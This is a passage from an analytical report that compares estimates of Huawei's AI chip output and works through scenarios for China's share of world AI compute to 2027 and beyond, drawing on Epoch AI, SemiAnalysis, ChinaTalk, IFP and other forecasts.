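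That 180,000 is very close to Kessler's ceiling of 200,000, though nothing he said confirms that he was counting only chips with Chinese dies.

The two figures of 400,000 have weaker support than the higher ones. McGuire based his median on reports of 300,000 to 400,000 chips, and Bloomberg's 300,000 covered only the 910C. Epoch AI's early figure was a target that Huawei seems to have far exceeded. Without these two figures and Kessler's, the estimates range from 700,000 to a million packages, so the highest is 1.4 times the lowest instead of five times. Most of the original spread therefore comes from definitions and outdated or partial reports. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many of the chips were 910Cs.

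### The spread for 2026

The forecasts for 2026 look much further apart, mainly because they make different assumptions about memory. Patel and colleagues expected 250,000 to 300,000 chips if Huawei had only Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips, of which 240,000 use Chinese HBM and the rest use slower memory or foreign HBM.

The two groups' estimates of how much memory CXMT will make are close, which is unsurprising because Epoch AI took its figure for CXMT's factory capacity from SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis's two million stacks of 16 gigabytes come to 32 million gigabytes, and Epoch AI's chip count implies about 34 million.

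They do disagree about slower memory, which SemiAnalysis dismissed, and about how much foreign memory Huawei would still have. The forecast of more than five million chips is for a scenario in which Huawei could buy all the HBM it wanted, so it is not the top of a range for actual output.

### Estimates that share their sources

Several of the estimates agree partly because they use the same evidence. Epoch AI says in its methodology that it bases Huawei's past chip counts directly on other analysts' estimates. Its figure of 800,000 for 2025 therefore summarises those estimates and can't confirm SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000.

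| Estimate | Where it gets its main inputs |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 and 2025 | Third-party analysts |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Huawei's reported 950PR plan, SemiAnalysis's figures for memory |
| Nvidia's report | CSIS, SemiAnalysis and banks |
| McGuire | The Commerce Department, press reports and Huawei's roadmap |

Quarterly figures can give a similar false impression. Voronoi lists 132,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei in the last quarter of 2025, which is a quarter of Epoch AI's 530,000 for the year. The chart seems to divide the annual estimate evenly among the four quarters, so it doesn't show whether Huawei's production was rising or falling.

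Three fairly separate kinds of evidence give between 700,000 and 812,000 chips for 2025: SemiAnalysis's model of dies and memory, the newspapers' sources inside or close to Huawei, and IDC's sales count. Huawei's reported revenue of $7.5 billion is also consistent with that range. The evidence for 2026 is thinner, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's own plan and there is no full-year sales count yet.

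Estimates of China's total stock of compute overlap even more. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Source of compute | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 0.6 to 1.8 million |
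| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal imports and Huawei's chips come from Epoch AI, and the smuggling estimate builds on CNAS's. News of the Supermicro case alone raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

A second ChinaTalk article estimates how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also reaches 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two writers worked separately and compared results only at the end. But the match is only weak support for the total, because the second estimate depends on an assumed utilisation rate. The article first calculates a need for 558,000 H100-equivalents at full utilisation, then divides by 20 percent. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 40 percent it would be 1.4 million.

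A reader's comment below the first ChinaTalk article gives a more independent figure, citing a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that puts the country's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If that is at FP16, it equals 1.6 million H100s, which is between the 1.4 million located in China without smuggled chips and the two million with them. The reader doesn't specify the precision, which could change the conversion a great deal.

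### What matters most for Huawei in 2027

Huawei's share of the world's new compute in 2027 depends on its supply of memory and wafers, and on how fast everyone else's compute grows. No published forecast covers all three, so the central case below combines Epoch AI's memory model with some assumptions.

| Memory | Chip | Chips in 2027 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 950DT, 96 GB | 600,000 | 300,000 |
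| Chinese HBM | 960DT | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Slower memory | 950PR | 1 million | 510,000 |
| Smuggled HBM | 950DT, 96 GB | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.9 million | 1.05 million |

Epoch AI's inputs imply that Huawei gets about 310,000 wafers of Chinese HBM for its 2027 chips, and that each wafer yields about 250 gigabytes of usable memory in 2026 and 500 in 2028. For 2027, the central case uses 370 gigabytes per wafer and splits the memory evenly between the 950DT and the 960DT. It also assumes that Huawei makes a million 950PRs, up from 750,000 in 2026, and gets the same amount of smuggled HBM as in 2026.

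For the rest of the world, it assumes Nvidia's output grows 2.1 times to 48 million H100-equivalents, on the way to Epoch AI's figure of nearly 100 million in 2028. If Nvidia keeps 65 percent of the total, the world adds about 74 million, and Huawei's share is 1.4 percent.

The next table changes one input at a time and ranks the inputs by their effect on that share.

| Input | Low case | High case | Huawei's share | Basis for the range |
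|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower memory | 500,000 | 2 million | 1.1% to 2.1% | Assumed |
| Chinese HBM wafers for Huawei | 90,000 | 465,000 | 0.9% to 1.8% | Assumed: a year's delay, or 50% more |
| SMIC wafers for Huawei | 4,900 a month | 12,600 a month | 0.8% to 1.4% | Totals from Morgan Stanley, Huawei's 70% share assumed |
| Growth in Nvidia's output | 2.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.2% to 1.7% | 2.7 is the 2025 rate, 1.5 assumed |
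| Usable HBM per wafer | 250 GB | 500 GB | 1.2% to 1.7% | Epoch AI's 2026 and 2028 levels |
| SMIC's yield on 950 dies | 20% | 50% | 1.2% to 1.4% | CSIS for the 910C, Morgan Stanley's long-run forecast |
| Smuggled HBM | none | enough for 200,000 chips | 1.4% to 1.5% | High case is Epoch AI's 2025 estimate |

The two largest effects come from assumed ranges, so the ranking is only as reliable as those assumptions. It makes sense that slower memory matters so much, because Huawei can add 950PRs without waiting for CXMT to master HBM, and those chips supply nearly half of Huawei's compute in the central case.

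Extra SMIC wafers don't help unless Huawei also gets more memory. The central case needs about 8,700 wafers a month, within the 12,600 that Huawei would get in Morgan Stanley's best case for 2027. Doubling the number of 950PRs would use almost all of the spare capacity. Morgan Stanley's forecast, made in 2025, may be too low, because SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, according to AI Central. But SMIC must start many of the wafers for 2027 chips in 2026, before it has finished expanding.

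Huawei's share also depends on which chip it makes, because the 960 uses so much HBM. Huawei would have 1.3 percent of world output if all the Chinese HBM went into 960DTs, and 1.6 percent if it all went into small 950DTs.

If every input took its favourable value, Huawei would make about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, or 3.5 percent of world output. With every input at its unfavourable value, it would make about 340,000, or 0.4 percent.

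### The arithmetic of China's share

A country's share of the world's compute at some later date is:

**share = (C + a) / (W + b)**

If a country starts with *C* of the world's total compute *W*, it then adds *a* while the world, including that country, adds *b*. Its share rises only if *a/b* is greater than *C/W*.

About two million of the world's 20.4 million H100-equivalents, or 9.8 percent, were in China at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips and those from Huawei's rivals. To keep that share, China has to get at least 9.8 percent of the world's new compute.

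The world's total AI compute is growing so fast that existing chips will soon be a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025. If 35 million H100-equivalents are added in 2026 and 74 million in 2027, it would reach about 129 million by the end of 2027. The three paths below use that total and show how much China adds over the two years, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | Low | Central | High |
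|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Other Chinese makers | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Legal Nvidia imports | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| China's share at the end of 2027, without new imports | 2.8% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| China's share at the end of 2027, with imports | 3.2% | 4.9% | 8.5% |

The low and high figures for Huawei in 2027 are the two extreme cases above. For 2026, the low figure assumes that no Chinese HBM arrives in time, and the high figure is 6 percent of Nvidia's output, the most that Epoch AI considers likely. The figures for other Chinese makers are assumptions.

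Smuggling continues at about its 2025 rate in the central path and doubles in the high path. In the high path, China also admits the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong and another million under the US cap, which would require a sharp change of policy in Beijing.

Imports raise China's holdings without adding much to the world total. IFP argues that H200s for China use scarce wafers, memory and packaging that would otherwise go into chips for American customers. So the table leaves the world total unchanged when China imports more.

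China's share falls in all six calculations, and roughly halves on the central path with imports. The narrower measure, which counts only Huawei's chips and legal Nvidia imports, also halves, from 5.4 to about 2.6 percent. China's stock still triples on the central path, from two million H100-equivalents to 6.4 million, so a company in China could have far more compute than it had in 2025.

China's share would be higher if growth slowed elsewhere. If the world added 35 million in 2027, the same as in 2026, China's share would be 7.1 percent at the end of the central path. If output instead kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2022, China's share would be about 3 percent.

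### Reaching 10 or 20 percent

China could still have 10 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, but only by importing many chips. On the central path, it has about 3.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and would need 12.9 million a year later to reach 10 percent. Chinese makers add about 1.8 million in 2027. The other 7.3 million would have to be imported, which is equivalent to 3.2 million Nvidia B300s, or 15 percent of Nvidia's output that year.

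Purchases on that scale have a precedent. McGuire reports that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese companies bought that share of the computing power Nvidia sells throughout 2027, China would end the year with 12 to 14 percent of the world's compute. For that to happen, the US government would have to allow sales of Nvidia's best chips from the start of the year, and the Chinese government would have to stop blocking purchases.

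To reach 20 percent by the same date, China would need 22 million H100-equivalents in one year, or 30 percent of the world's output. Even if Chinese factories produced as much as in the central case, China would have to buy over 40 percent of Nvidia's output.

Sales of a weaker Blackwell could raise China's share more gradually. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. Approving the B30A, a Blackwell that Nvidia designed for China, would cut the ratio to less than four. China would then get over 20 percent of the two countries' new compute, and its share of the stock would move towards that level if sales continued for several years. IFP's figure of 31 now looks too high, because Chinese makers should add about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about a twentieth of what the United States will probably gain.

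Without imports, China is unlikely to hold 10 percent of the world's AI compute before the 2030s. At the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030, Huawei makes 18 million H100-equivalents that year. If other Chinese makers added nine million, and world output reached 154 million in 2028 and then stopped growing, China would account for 17.5 percent of output in 2030. If China also added 3.7 million in 2028 and 12 million in 2029, its share of the total stock would be about 8 percent in 2030 and would reach 10 percent at the end of 2031.

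If world output instead doubled between 2028 and 2030, the same 27 million would be less than 9 percent of new compute, so China's share of the stock couldn't reach 10 percent at that rate. It wouldn't reach 20 percent in either case, because China's share of the stock can't rise above its share of new compute.

Retiring old chips would make the stock respond faster to recent production, but it would barely change the results for 2027. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical lifespan at three to six years. Chips from 2022 to 2024 will make up about 5 percent of the world's compute by the end of 2027, down from a third at the end of 2025.

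### Outside projections

Other forecasters have expected China to do better than this. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that China would keep about 12 percent of the world's compute through 2027. The forecast for the world total was too low, at least so far:

| End of year | World total in Dean | World total from later estimates |
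|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 20.4 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 55 million |
| 2027 | 100 million | about 129 million |

Twelve percent of Dean's total for 2027 is 12 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice the 6.4 million in the central path. Dean's figure is higher partly because it includes compute that Chinese companies use abroad. Dean assigns China half of the compute in the "rest of the world" because so much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies may rent it or smuggle the chips home. Dean projects that China's four largest internet companies will own only 8 percent of the world total in 2027.

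Adding rented compute brings the central path closer to Dean's. If the one million rented H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates for 2025 grew as fast as the world total, Chinese companies would rent about 5 percent of the world's compute in 2027. Together with the 4.9 percent in China, they would have about 10 percent to use, still down from about 15 percent at the end of 2025.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's future in AI, projects that China's share will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. It follows forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, so the two projections are not independent. An earlier draft gives the AI Futures Project's own figures as 11 percent in 2026 and nearly 16 percent by the end of the decade.

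These shares measure electrical power in gigawatts. Chinese chips need more power for the same amount of computing, so China has 11.5 percent of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5 percent measured in H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, Europe 2031's 15 percent would be about 6.5 percent of the world's computing power. If Nvidia's chips become more efficient faster than Huawei's, China could gain share in gigawatts while losing it in computing power.
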